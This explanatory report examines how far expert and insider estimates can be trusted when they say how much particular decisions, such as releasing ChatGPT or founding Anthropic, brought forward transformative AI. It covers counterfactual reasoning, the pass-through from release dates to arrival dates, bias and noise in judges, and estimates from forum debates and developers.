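# How reliable are expert and insider judgments of how much a decision sped up AI?

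## What is being judged, and why can it not be checked directly?

Researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies often estimate how many weeks, months or years sooner advanced AI will arrive because of a particular decision, such as releasing a product or founding a company. For example, they might estimate how much later transformative AI would arrive if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. OpenAI, an American company, put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a "low-key research preview", according to Semafor's *ChatGPT turns 3* (2025). Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who make these estimates refer instead to AGI, artificial general intelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, and it need not arrive on the same date as transformative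 AI.

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the people concerned had not taken the decision. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier something in AI happens because of the decision. For transformative AI it is a subtraction:

counterfactual acceleration = (arrival date without the decision) − (arrival date with the decision)

If transformative AI arrives in June 2035, but would have arrived in September 2035 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the acceleration from the release is three months. A negative number would mean that the decision delayed transformative AI.

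Nobody can observe more than one of those two dates. The statistician Paul Holland gave this obstacle its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the difference between the unit's response under that treatment and the response it would show under another. In Holland's example, a fourth-grade child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can observe the child's test score at the end, but not the score the same child would have got after a year of the standard programme.

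Holland described two ways round the problem. One is to assume that the unit behaves the same way each time, as most of us do when we compare a light switch's off and on positions. The other is to give the treatment to some units, withhold it from others and compare the averages, which yields an average effect for the group but not the effect on any single member. Neither is possible with ChatGPT, because the unit is the whole history of AI. OpenAI cannot return investors, rivals and the public to October 2022 and rerun events without the product, and there are no other worlds to average over. Holland added that people may still have knowledge relevant to the missing value, and that is true here. A well-informed person knows something about how long models take to train and what persuades investors to invest, but has to use judgment to turn that knowledge into an estimate of how much ChatGPT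 sped up AI.

The ChatGPT question is harder than Holland's schoolchild example because transformative AI has not arrived yet. The judge has to forecast both when it will arrive and when it would have arrived without the decision, then subtract one date from the other. Many errors are common to both forecasts, so they cancel. Someone who has no idea whether transformative AI will come in 2030 or 2050 might still have good reasons to think that one product release moved the date by weeks rather than years.

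Tetlock and Belkin (2020) point out in *Counterfactual thought experiments in world politics* that historians have reasoned about unobserved alternatives for at least two thousand years. Tacitus, for example, grieved over the emperor that Germanicus would have made. Despite this long practice, historians have had little feedback on whether their judgments were right. When IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up a programme on such judgments, its description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that little research had measured which methods give accurate answers.

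### One decision, several effects

"How much did ChatGPT speed up AI?" is really a bundle of questions. The release shift is the change a decision makes to the date of a particular product or model. The arrival shift is the change it makes to the date at which transformative AI arrives. Pass-through is the fraction of the release shift that carries over:

arrival shift = pass-through × release shift

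Suppose a decision brings a chatbot out six months early. Transformative AI then arrives three months early if the pass-through is 0.5, but about nine days early if it is 0.05. So a person can be right about the six months and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much sooner transformative AI arrives.

The size of the pass-through depends largely on what investment responds to. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its researchers would have gone on working, and GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, would have been about as capable and impressive. If investors respond to what AI systems can visibly do, releasing ChatGPT early brought forward a few months of excitement and little else, and the pass-through is low. If the rush of money and talent instead starts when the public first takes notice, and then needs a fixed amount of time to build up, an early release brings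 the whole rush forward and the pass-through is close to one. The true value could easily lie between these.

To justify a figure above one, one has to show that the steps toward transformative AI became shorter, because bringing every step forward by three months brings the end forward by only three months. One can argue that early money pays for chips and researchers, that these speed up the next round of models, and that AI systems then begin to help build their successors. But most of those events would have happened anyway at some point before transformative AI, so their happening earlier doesn't show that the steps became shorter. At least one effect would lower the figure, since a famous product also gets politicians' attention sooner, and they may regulate.

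Investment is a separate effect, and whether it rose in 2023 depends on what counts as investment. *The 2024 AI Index Report* (Stanford HAI, 2024) found that funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) nearly octupled that year, to $25.2 billion, while total private investment in AI fell. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 40.6%, to 1,812, but the share of American job postings that were for AI positions fell from 2.0% to 1.6%. People could therefore select figures from this report either to support or to dispute the claim that ChatGPT flooded the field with resources.

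None of these figures measures the effect of ChatGPT in Holland's sense, either. In a summary of the same report, Stanford HAI invited readers to call the jump in generative AI funding "the ChatGPT effect". That jump is the change from 2022 to 2023. The effect of ChatGPT would be the difference between 2023 as it was and 2023 without ChatGPT, which might also have been a very good year for generative AI. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion had already set off a boom before ChatGPT. That boom was part of the reason OpenAI went ahead with ChatGPT, according to a Forbes report that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in a post for ChatGPT's third anniversary (2025).

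Competitors' responses also matter. GZERO Media describes how Alphabet, Google's parent company, put all its AI talent under one head and rushed out its own chatbot, while Meta released a range of open-source models and Amazon put $4 billion into Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Having more companies in the race may bring transformative AI closer, or it may mostly change who gets there first and how carefully. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that the ChatGPT release had moved the arrival date by only one to four weeks, but also suggested, without contradiction, that the entry of more people into the field was probably the more important effect.

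Claims about a company slowing down need the same care. At the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that he called a six-week delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. That is a reasonable claim about Anthropic's place in the race, but the six weeks refer to the start of training. The release might slip by more or less than that, and if rivals carry on as before, the arrival date of transformative AI might hardly change.

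### Compared with what?

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. Anyone judging how much a decision sped up AI therefore has to specify what would have happened without it, and different assumptions give different answers.

The first alternative is a world in which OpenAI never releases ChatGPT. This was a real possibility. OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* relays an interview in which Lightcap, the company's chief operating officer, recalled that executives spent an entire meeting a few weeks before the launch on whether to release the tool at all. According to the Forbes report that Willison quotes, OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular domains, and came back to it in November after those tools had failed to catch on inside the company. But this alternative is incomplete,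 because it doesn't specify what OpenAI does with its next model or which company releases the first popular chatbot. ChatGPT also has no release date in this world, so the release shift has to refer to the first chatbot of comparable quality from anyone.

If ChatGPT had instead been released six months later, at the end of May 2023, the release shift would be six months by stipulation, and all the uncertainty would be in the pass-through. That depends on whether GPT-4 would still have come out in March. If so, GPT-4 would have surprised the public, and ChatGPT's earlier release brought the field attention about three and a half months sooner. If GPT-4 would have been delayed too, the earlier release mattered more.

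A third possibility is that the same people would have done similar work elsewhere. This comes up most naturally with the founding of companies, since the researchers who joined OpenAI would probably have worked on AI anyway. It also applies to methods such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that the ChatGPT team would have built RLHF "or something else equally good" even if nobody had developed it beforehand. An opponent in the discussion pointed out that, among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had set up its own RLHF. The dispute is about what would have happened without the earlier work, so figures on ChatGPT's success could not settle it.

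A decision can have an effect even if "someone else would have done it." If someone else would have done it two years later, the decision may have brought that product forward by two years. As a participant in the same discussion put it, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." Two people who answer "a few weeks" and "several years" may not disagree about any fact, because one may be imagining what would have happened without a single release and the other what would have happened without the whole company.

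### Who does the judging

An insider is someone who took part in the decision or has a stake in the organisation that made it. Insiders know things about the alternative that nobody else does. For example, outsiders could not have known that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot until the press reported it. Insiders know less about how the world will respond. In the interviews that Willison collects, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says that nobody at the company was very enthusiastic about ChatGPT, and John Schulman, whose team built it, says that he expected it to gain a following but to be far less popular than it became. Estimating an arrival shift requires both kinds of knowledge.

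Insiders also have the most to gain. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) puts the proceeds of Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 at $81 billion, the largest on record. With this much money involved, we can't assume that a company's leaders are disinterested when they describe its importance. But their bias could go either way, because an insider may want investors to believe they changed history and critics who think AI is dangerous to believe they changed very little.

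Outside researchers work from public information such as release dates, funding figures, published papers and details companies have let slip. They usually have no shares to protect, but they do have reputations and earlier published opinions, and some work for organisations that campaign for faster or slower development. Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events and keep score, typically know less about any one company, but they habitually check their own accuracy. They can measure their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen. Scoring rewards forecasters for being right, but it can't be applied to a question about a world without ChatGPT, because the answer can never be observed.

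The roles overlap. The LessWrong post about RLHF is by someone who had worked on RLHF and was therefore an insider to that work, whether or not they were also an insider to the ChatGPT release.

### Errors and strategic statements

Bias is error in one direction. Noise is scatter. Suppose that the true arrival shift is four weeks. Judges whose answers range from one week to seven, and average four, are noisy. Judges who all answer "about ten weeks" are biased. For the average squared error of a single judge there is a standard formula:

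mean squared error = bias² + variance

Averaging the answers of *n* independent judges divides the variance by *n* but doesn't reduce any bias they share. Suppose each judge has the same bias of three weeks and a standard deviation of six weeks. A single judge's typical error is then 6.7 weeks, the square root of 9 + 36. Averaging 36 such judges lowers it to 3.2 weeks, the square root of 9 + 1, and adding more judges cannot lower it below three. The calculation also assumes that the judges are independent, and people who read the same forum posts aren't independent.

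We can estimate the noise in expert judgments by asking several people and seeing how much their answers differ, but measuring bias requires the true value, which we can't observe here. If experts agree closely on the effect of ChatGPT, they may be accurate or they may share a mistake, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

Several psychological biases could affect these judgments. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge causes and responsibility in one's own favour. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable or inevitable once one knows it. Anchoring is the pull that a number already in mind exerts on a later estimate. Unpacking, which means splitting a possibility into detailed scenarios, tends to make people judge it more probable. A dated document or forecast written before the outcome was known gives some protection, at least against hindsight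 bias. On the day ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an early demo of what's possible". His announcement is such a record, unlike his colleagues' later recollections of what they had expected.

All of these are honest mistakes, in which the judge believes the answer. A strategic statement is different because the speaker chooses it for its effect on the audience and may privately think something else. In an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training of its most capable models in September and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports. The essay also argued for shared standards that would keep cautious companies from falling behind. The claimed disadvantage may well be real, but OpenAI had a reason to claim it either way because it supports the essay's argument.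 Outsiders cannot check how far ahead OpenAI would have been without the pause.

One test of sincerity is whether the speaker would lose money, reputation or political standing by backing down. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls statements and actions that meet this test "costly signals". A public promise to delay training can be a costly signal, since others can see whether the company breaks it, but an estimate of how much the delay matters cannot easily be one, because no event will ever show that it was false. Even a company that gives up six weeks of training shows only that it sincerely wants to be careful, and its estimate of the arrival shift could still be badly wrong.

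## What numbers have researchers given, and why do they differ?

Two forum discussions from 2023 are unusually good records of how people arrive at such numbers. In each, people who disagreed asked one another for figures and explained their assumptions. They often described their own figures as guesses.

### ChatGPT as a $10 billion investment

One discussion took place in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, which Paul Christiano published in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and he wrote the post to explain why he still thought that work had been a good idea. If RLHF had greatly sped up AI, he would be partly responsible. His main opponent, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had been arguing for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI products,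 so he had an earlier opinion to defend.

Habryka first guessed that ChatGPT had done about as much for AI capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model.

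Christiano disagreed with both parts of this. He thought OpenAI could have had a similar success by training the model on examples of good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy to try, and because most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. He thought they would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. He therefore preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. If investors spend $10 billion in December instead of the following March, total investment doesn't rise by $10 billion.

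In February 2023 Habryka treated Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft had added to its search engine Bing, as a test of the claim about RLHF. Users had quickly got Sydney to behave aggressively, and Habryka called it "economically unviable". He believed, based on guesses by another commenter outside Microsoft, that the company had trained it with the next best method after RLHF. If he was right, RLHF determined whether a company could sell such a chatbot. But the guesses may have been wrong, and even if they were correct, Sydney would only be evidence of how RLHF affected ChatGPT's quality, not of how investors would have behaved without ChatGPT.

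Much of the disagreement between Habryka and Christiano was about what counts as investment. Habryka guessed that AI investment in 2023 totalled between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going into new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly. An extra $10 billion would increase that total by 2–5%, and Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree with an increase of that size.

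The total is uncertain. Another participant calculated that $50 billion at a single large technology company would pay for about 55,000 people, assuming salaries of $300,000 and twice that amount per person for equipment. This participant thought that was too many for companies with 100,000 to 200,000 employees, and guessed that the big companies were spending closer to $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies brings the total to $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion is nearly 7% of that. It would be 40% of the $25.2 billion that the AI Index counted as funding for generative AI that year.

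### From dollars to weeks

Christiano then converted the percentage into time, guessing that raising total investment by 2–5% could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. He didn't show a calculation, but he listed some factors it would depend on: how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth feeds on itself, how quickly returns diminish, and how much skilled people matter compared with money.

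A simple model shows why the growth rate matters. Suppose that investment multiplies by *G* every year and that the arrival of AGI depends only on how much people have invested. If a product permanently raises investment by a fraction *x*, the field reaches each level of investment earlier by

time gained = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*G*) years

When investment triples every year, an extra 2% gains about 0.9 weeks and an extra 5% about 2.3 weeks, which is close to Christiano's range. When investment doubles every year, the same percentages gain 1.5 and 3.7 weeks. When it grows by 30% a year, they gain about 4 and 10 weeks. Extra money saves more time in a slowly growing field because the field would have taken longer to reach the same level of investment without it.

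Habryka accepted that Christiano's numbers were reasonable but estimated 8–16 weeks, mainly because he expected the money ChatGPT attracted to be aimed at AGI much more directly than most AI investment. He therefore counted each dollar as three to five ordinary ones. He based this multiplier on an earlier estimate, in which he had "randomly guessed" that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI's arrival ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. He said he was hugely uncertain about the tenfold figure.

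Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives between three and ten weeks, so the multiplier can't account for the whole difference. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. That small chance can raise his estimate a lot, because he was giving an expected value, which averages all the possibilities weighted by how likely they are. If there were a 95% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by six weeks and a 5% chance that it did so by two years, the expected value would be about eleven weeks, nearly double the most likely answer. Two people could therefore agree on what probably happened and still give very different estimates, because one of them thinks an extreme outcome is slightly more likely.

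The estimates in weeks left out some effects. Habryka worried that regulation would be harder to pass with Microsoft and Google both racing ahead. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome regulation, since they can afford the costs and their smaller competitors can't. They disagreed about the direction of this effect, and neither tried to estimate its size.

### Do the effects have to add up to 100%?

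Before they agreed on the 2–5%, Christiano complained that Habryka's method would assign far more credit than there was to assign. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion, how much should go to the existence of OpenAI, to the invention of the transformer (the type of neural network behind these models), to Google's early decision not to build larger language models, or to Microsoft's willingness to invest? Christiano said these sources had to add up to 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%".

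In reply, Habryka guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that about half of this variation depends on which products take off. With investment of $200–500 billion, that half comes to $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of it, which he thought was fair for by far the biggest AI product in years.

Later in the discussion Christiano pointed out a flaw in his own objection, and the correction helped his opponent. Variances have to add up to 100%, but effect sizes don't. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for independent causes

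variance of the total = sum of the variances of the causes

Suppose that 100 independent causes each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Each contributes 10² = 100 to the variance, for a total of 10,000, so the standard deviation is √10,000 = 100, or $100 billion. It takes a hundred such causes, rather than ten, to produce a standard deviation ten times the size of each effect, because the increases and decreases partly offset each other.

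Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics "a bit wrong". If we treat his $50–125 billion as a standard deviation, an effect of $10 billion accounts for only 4% of the variance at the low end and 0.6% at the high end, so his claim was much more modest than his budget had made it look.

The correction still assumes that the causes are independent, and these aren't. When causes need each other, their counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total, even if each is calculated correctly. ChatGPT needed OpenAI, the transformer and the decision to release it. Supposing that nobody else filled the gap, removing any one of the three would eliminate the same $10 billion, so their effects add up to $30 billion when the total was only $10 billion.

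So Christiano can't refute an estimate just by showing that the effects add up to too much. But adding them up is still a useful rough check when the causes are separate events, such as a series of launches by different companies. If someone credits each of a hundred launches with three months of acceleration, the total is 25 years, which is probably too high.

### Christiano on his own work

Long after writing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano added a footnote about his personal contribution. He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

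Christiano's percentage and his number of days agree. The four years from 2017 to 2020 contain 1,461 days, of which 0.2% is about three days and 0.5% is about a week. His ranking is also possible. If he came 100th and contributed 0.3%, the top hundred people together contributed at least 30%, which leaves up to 70% for everyone else. But this shows only that his figures are consistent, since he could have started with the wrong percentage and calculated the days from it.

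The conversion also assumes a pass-through of about one, meaning that a day of progress gained in 2019 makes powerful AI arrive about a day sooner. At a pass-through of 0.1, his few days would shrink to a few hours. The pass-through is arguably higher for research than for a product launch, since research adds to what people know how to do, while a launch mostly shows what a company can already do. But other researchers might have made the same advances a little later, which would put the pass-through for research below one too.

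Christiano wrote that one person speeding up AI by a few days is in some sense a big acceleration, and that the figure could be debated in either direction.

### Anthropic's existence

The other discussion began in June 2023 with Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, which set out ways to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. One was to have a successful AI company that was more careful than its rivals. Karnofsky argued that such a company need not speed up AI much, as long as it released nothing more advanced than what other companies had already released.

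Karnofsky disclosed in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* that his wife was a co-founder and the president of Anthropic and owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought this might affect his views but warned readers against assuming it did so in any particular way. He later joined Anthropic, as Robert Wiblin mentions in his introduction to a July 2025 interview with him.

A commenter objected that a company near the frontier puts pressure on the leader even if it never takes the lead. Karnofsky agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it would be small in a field with many players, and asked for a number. The commenter replied that, over the previous nine months, Anthropic's existence had led to two significant product features that would not otherwise have appeared and had brought AI forward by three to five months. The commenter favoured public campaigns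 to limit how fast AI companies could race, and so had a commitment on the other side of the dispute.

They disagreed partly about how many serious competitors there were. The commenter thought that practically nobody apart from OpenAI and Anthropic had products at that level, although Google had by then rushed out a chatbot of its own. In the commenter's view, OpenAI could have rested for longer after ChatGPT, and again after GPT-4, if Anthropic hadn't existed, but now it had to respond to a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that could take in about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once. If OpenAI's managers were worried about Google anyway, Anthropic's absence would have reduced the pressure much less.

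The estimate of three to five months rested mostly on the claim that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. It isn't obvious how Anthropic could have sped up ChatGPT's release, since it had not yet released a chatbot itself, but leaks are one possible route. In another forum discussion, a participant gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in large part because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, says the company had the opposite effect by holding Claude back in 2022, which he says probably gained the world a few months, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*.

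### An earlier product and an earlier arrival

Karnofsky said he disagreed with the estimate on several grounds but focused on one. He thought that even if Anthropic had caused OpenAI to release a product some months earlier, it was a big leap to conclude that transformative AI would arrive earlier by the same number of months. In this report's terms, the commenter had estimated a release shift and then assumed a pass-through of at least one.

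A release shift of three months, which is about 91 days, or of five months gives these arrival shifts:

| Pass-through | Three-month release shift | Five-month release shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 days | 15 days |
| 25% | 23 days | 38 days |
| 50% | 46 days | 76 days |
| 100% | 3 months | 5 months |

The commenter replied that the effects compound, because an earlier product brings earlier investment, more demand for computing power and more talent, and because AI helps to build better AI. On this view, three months would be the least that Anthropic had contributed. The commenter added that ChatGPT had changed the whole industry, so what usually happens with product releases was a poor guide to its effects.

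Karnofsky did not think three months was a minimum. The companies already in the field had enough money to go at close to full speed in the few months between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and he thought newcomers mattered much less over such a short period. He guessed that investment responds partly to public excitement and partly to what AI systems can visibly do, and he expected revenue to matter a lot.

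He also couldn't see how the total speedup could exceed three months, since moving every step forward by the same amount doesn't shorten the time between steps. Suppose transformative AI comes ten years after the product. For a release three months earlier to make transformative AI arrive six months earlier, those ten years would have to shrink by three months, or 2.5%. That is conceivable, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for it.

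Karnofsky added the condition that there be enough time for the extra money and talent to matter either way. If transformative AI were only two years off, some of the investment prompted by an early release might otherwise have come too late to contribute. So the case for a pass-through above one is stronger for people who expect transformative AI soon.

Karnofsky had himself been considerably more worried about this kind of acceleration in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out.

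### Claude 3 and the years since

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of models it presented as ahead of its competitors, and the argument started again. The forum user simeon_c guessed that Claude 3 would bring forward OpenAI's next generation of models by about three months, and tentatively suggested that it would bring AGI forward by more than that, because each release speeds up development. According to their profile, simeon_c had created SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, and ML for Good, which teaches people about AI safety.

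A post from the same period, *Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* (2024), considered where OpenAI could save those three months. It could shorten the initial training of its next model, the later training on human feedback, the safety testing or the work on the product. Shortening the training would make it harder to beat Claude 3, which left the testing and the product work. The post concluded that Claude 3 probably wouldn't cause an earlier release at all. After all, OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, known as Pi Day, which suggested that the company wasn't trying to save every week. One reader disagreed, arguing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not let Claude seem better for long.

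Knowing where the time comes from also helps estimate the pass-through. If OpenAI skips a month of safety testing, its customers get the model a month earlier, but its researchers were already working on the next one and may gain nothing. The release shift is then one month, while the arrival shift may be close to zero. If OpenAI instead gives its researchers more computing power because it feels threatened, the arrival shift could be large even if the next release date stays the same.

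*Was releasing Claude 3 net negative* also considered whether competitors could learn new techniques from Claude 3. It estimated that this sped up AI by three months at worst, and its best guess was that OpenAI already knew about any advances involved. The three-month figure is an upper limit, so it shouldn't be averaged with other people's central estimates.

People outside the companies seem to have given few explicit estimates since then. Critics have accused Anthropic's founders of shortening the time to AGI by starting a competitor to OpenAI, but they do not usually say by how much. Estimates of the effect of founding OpenAI are also scarce. When the question came up in the 2023 discussion, Habryka answered that this effect was hard to separate from everything else.

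No outside researcher appears to have published an estimate, in weeks or months, of how much the pauses and delays of 2026 shifted the arrival of transformative AI. Such estimates could vary widely. For example, if Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next training run delays the release by the full six weeks, transformative AI would arrive about four days later if 10% of the release delay carries over to it, and six weeks later if all of it does.

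### What produces the spread

Set side by side, the estimates range from a few days to several months, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Who | Decision or event | Estimate | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days | Arrival of powerful AI |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Arrival of AGI |
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Arrival of AGI |
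| Commenter on Karnofsky's post | Existence of Anthropic, over nine months | 3–5 months | Arrival of AI, inferred from earlier releases |
| simeon_c | Release of Claude 3 | About 3 months | OpenAI's next generation of models |

Only Christiano and Habryka gave figures for the same decision and the same outcome, so theirs is the only real disagreement in the table that we can measure. The middles of their ranges differ by a factor of about five.

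We can express this difference as a pass-through. Suppose that, without ChatGPT, the public would have discovered what language models could do when GPT-4 came out, 104 days after ChatGPT's release. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks then implies a pass-through of 7% to 27%, and Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks implies 54% to 108%. Neither of them committed to this alternative, and Habryka may have imagined a world in which the race between Google and Microsoft started much later or never became so intense. In that case, his implied pass-through would be lower, and he and Christiano would disagree mostly about the release shift.

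By the end, both could accept that $10 billion was 2–5% of the total, but the estimated speedup still depends heavily on other assumptions. In the simple model above, if investment triples every year, an extra 2% brings AGI forward by less than a week. If investment grows by only 30% a year and each extra dollar counts for five, an extra 5% brings it forward by about ten months. A sensible person might have defended any of these inputs in early 2023.

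Every estimate leans the way you would expect given the speaker's stake. The former RLHF researcher gave the low estimate for ChatGPT, and the man who had warned about RLHF gave the high one. Karnofsky, who has family ties to Anthropic, thought the company's effect was small, while the supporter of campaigns against racing thought it was large. This doesn't prove bias, because people also choose their work and causes based on what they already believe. Someone who thought RLHF would bring AGI dangerously close would have been less likely to spend four years working on it.

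Christiano traced his disagreement with Habryka to a more general difference. He tends to think that fundamentals matter, such as better hardware and steadily improving models, and that if one team doesn't build something useful, another soon will. Habryka recalled, though he said he might be wrong, that Christiano had once used the same reasoning to doubt that RLHF would matter much commercially, since companies keen on capabilities would otherwise have been working on it already. Christiano described Habryka as seeing events as more contingent and random. If that's right, they would have disagreed about many other famous products, and Christiano said he found Habryka's explanations implausible for other technologies too.

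## What have AI developers said about their own effect on the race?

AI developers rarely estimate by how many weeks or months their own work shifted AI's arrival. Some say someone else would have done the same work anyway. Others say their company made the race slower or safer, or that the world is better off getting AI early, and a few admit they sped up AI. The same person often makes several of these claims. Dario Amodei, who helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, has made versions of most of them.

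### "Somebody else would have"

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early neural network research that ChatGPT depends on. When he left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. He called it an excuse, so he may not have meant it as a considered estimate.

In late 2025, the interviewer Jany Hejuan Zhao asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he regretted his part in AI. He replied that without him "things might have been delayed a week or two", according to the transcript in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He contrasted himself with Newton and Einstein, whose absence he thought would have delayed things a lot.

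Hinton's evidence was that many other people were working on similar ideas. But he also recalled that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people in the world were doing so, which gave each of them a reasonable chance of finding the next good idea. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, removing one of a hundred for 20 years delays the field by 1% of 20 years, or about ten weeks. By this estimate, an average member of the hundred mattered at least five times as much as Hinton says he did, and Hinton, who won both a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award, was well above average.

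His figure could still be right. If neural networks couldn't do much until computers became faster, other researchers had years to find the same ideas before anyone could make real use of them. A long delay to the ideas would then have delayed the products only briefly.

Hinton's figure also looks odd next to Paul Christiano's. Christiano guessed that four years of work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days, or about a day per year of work. Hinton's one or two weeks, spread over the forty years since the 1980s, come to less than half a day per year. Perhaps work done in 2019 mattered more than work done in 1986. Or perhaps neither man had a way to measure his effect, and both "a few days" and "a week or two" just meant that it was small.

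Hinton said that he didn't feel "that guilty" because his absence would have made so little difference, so he took some comfort in the low figure. It also meant he deserved less credit, and in the same answer he complained that the media like to credit one person with the work of many. Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013, but by 2025 he was retired and spent his time warning people about AI, so it's hard to see how a low figure would have benefited him financially.

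A year earlier, in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), Hinton said that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, although superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was coming faster than he had expected. This defense depends on what he knew at the time, not on what would have happened without him, so it could hold even if he had brought AI forward by ten years.

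Hinton told Zhao that Google was the first company to develop big chatbots and had them working pretty well, but kept them from the public partly because it didn't want to interfere with its search business. If he is right, somebody else could have released a popular chatbot if ChatGPT hadn't existed. But Google would still have had a search business to protect in 2023, so it might have kept waiting. People who say somebody else would have released one often have evidence only that somebody else was able to.

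### Rivals and trends

Countries can make the same argument about each other. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January he had called the coming transition "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). An inevitable transition can still come sooner or later, so we can't tell from either remark how much Anthropic changed the date.

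The gap between competitors is more useful for estimating a company's effect on the race. If the second-place company is four months behind and would have worked at the same speed without the leader, each new level of capability would have arrived four months later had the leader never existed. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). On these figures, removing one American company would delay the frontier by a few months at most, and removing all of them would delay it by 6–12 months.

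Followers probably move faster when they have a leader, because they copy its methods and their investors look at its revenue. Critics of the argument that somebody else would have done it anyway point out that Google, which invented the transformer, put large sums into language models only after ChatGPT had alarmed its managers. A small gap between two companies might mean that the second would soon have got there alone, or that it got there quickly by following the first.

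Amodei played down a rival's effect by pointing to a trend. In March 2025, a couple of months after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed Washington with a cheap and capable model, he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the cost of a given level of model intelligence falls about fourfold every year. DeepSeek was "just another data point on the cost reduction curve", he said, according to the transcript of CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. But he found it significant and worrying that a Chinese company could now compete with American ones.

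If landing on the curve meant that a model had no effect, almost no model would ever have had one, because the curve consists of models like DeepSeek's and Anthropic's. The trend shows how fast costs fell with all these companies at work, not how fast they would have fallen without one of them. Amodei also had reasons to prefer this account, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic and he was arguing that DeepSeek's success didn't discredit American controls on chip exports.

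He was less modest about his own group. He said that in 2019 and 2020 he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise that AI models keep improving as developers add computing power and data, and that he couldn't overemphasise how unlikely this seemed at the time. The more unlikely it seemed, the longer the rest of the field would probably have taken to act on it without them. So the claim makes him look like a better scientist, but also more responsible for how fast AI developed afterwards.

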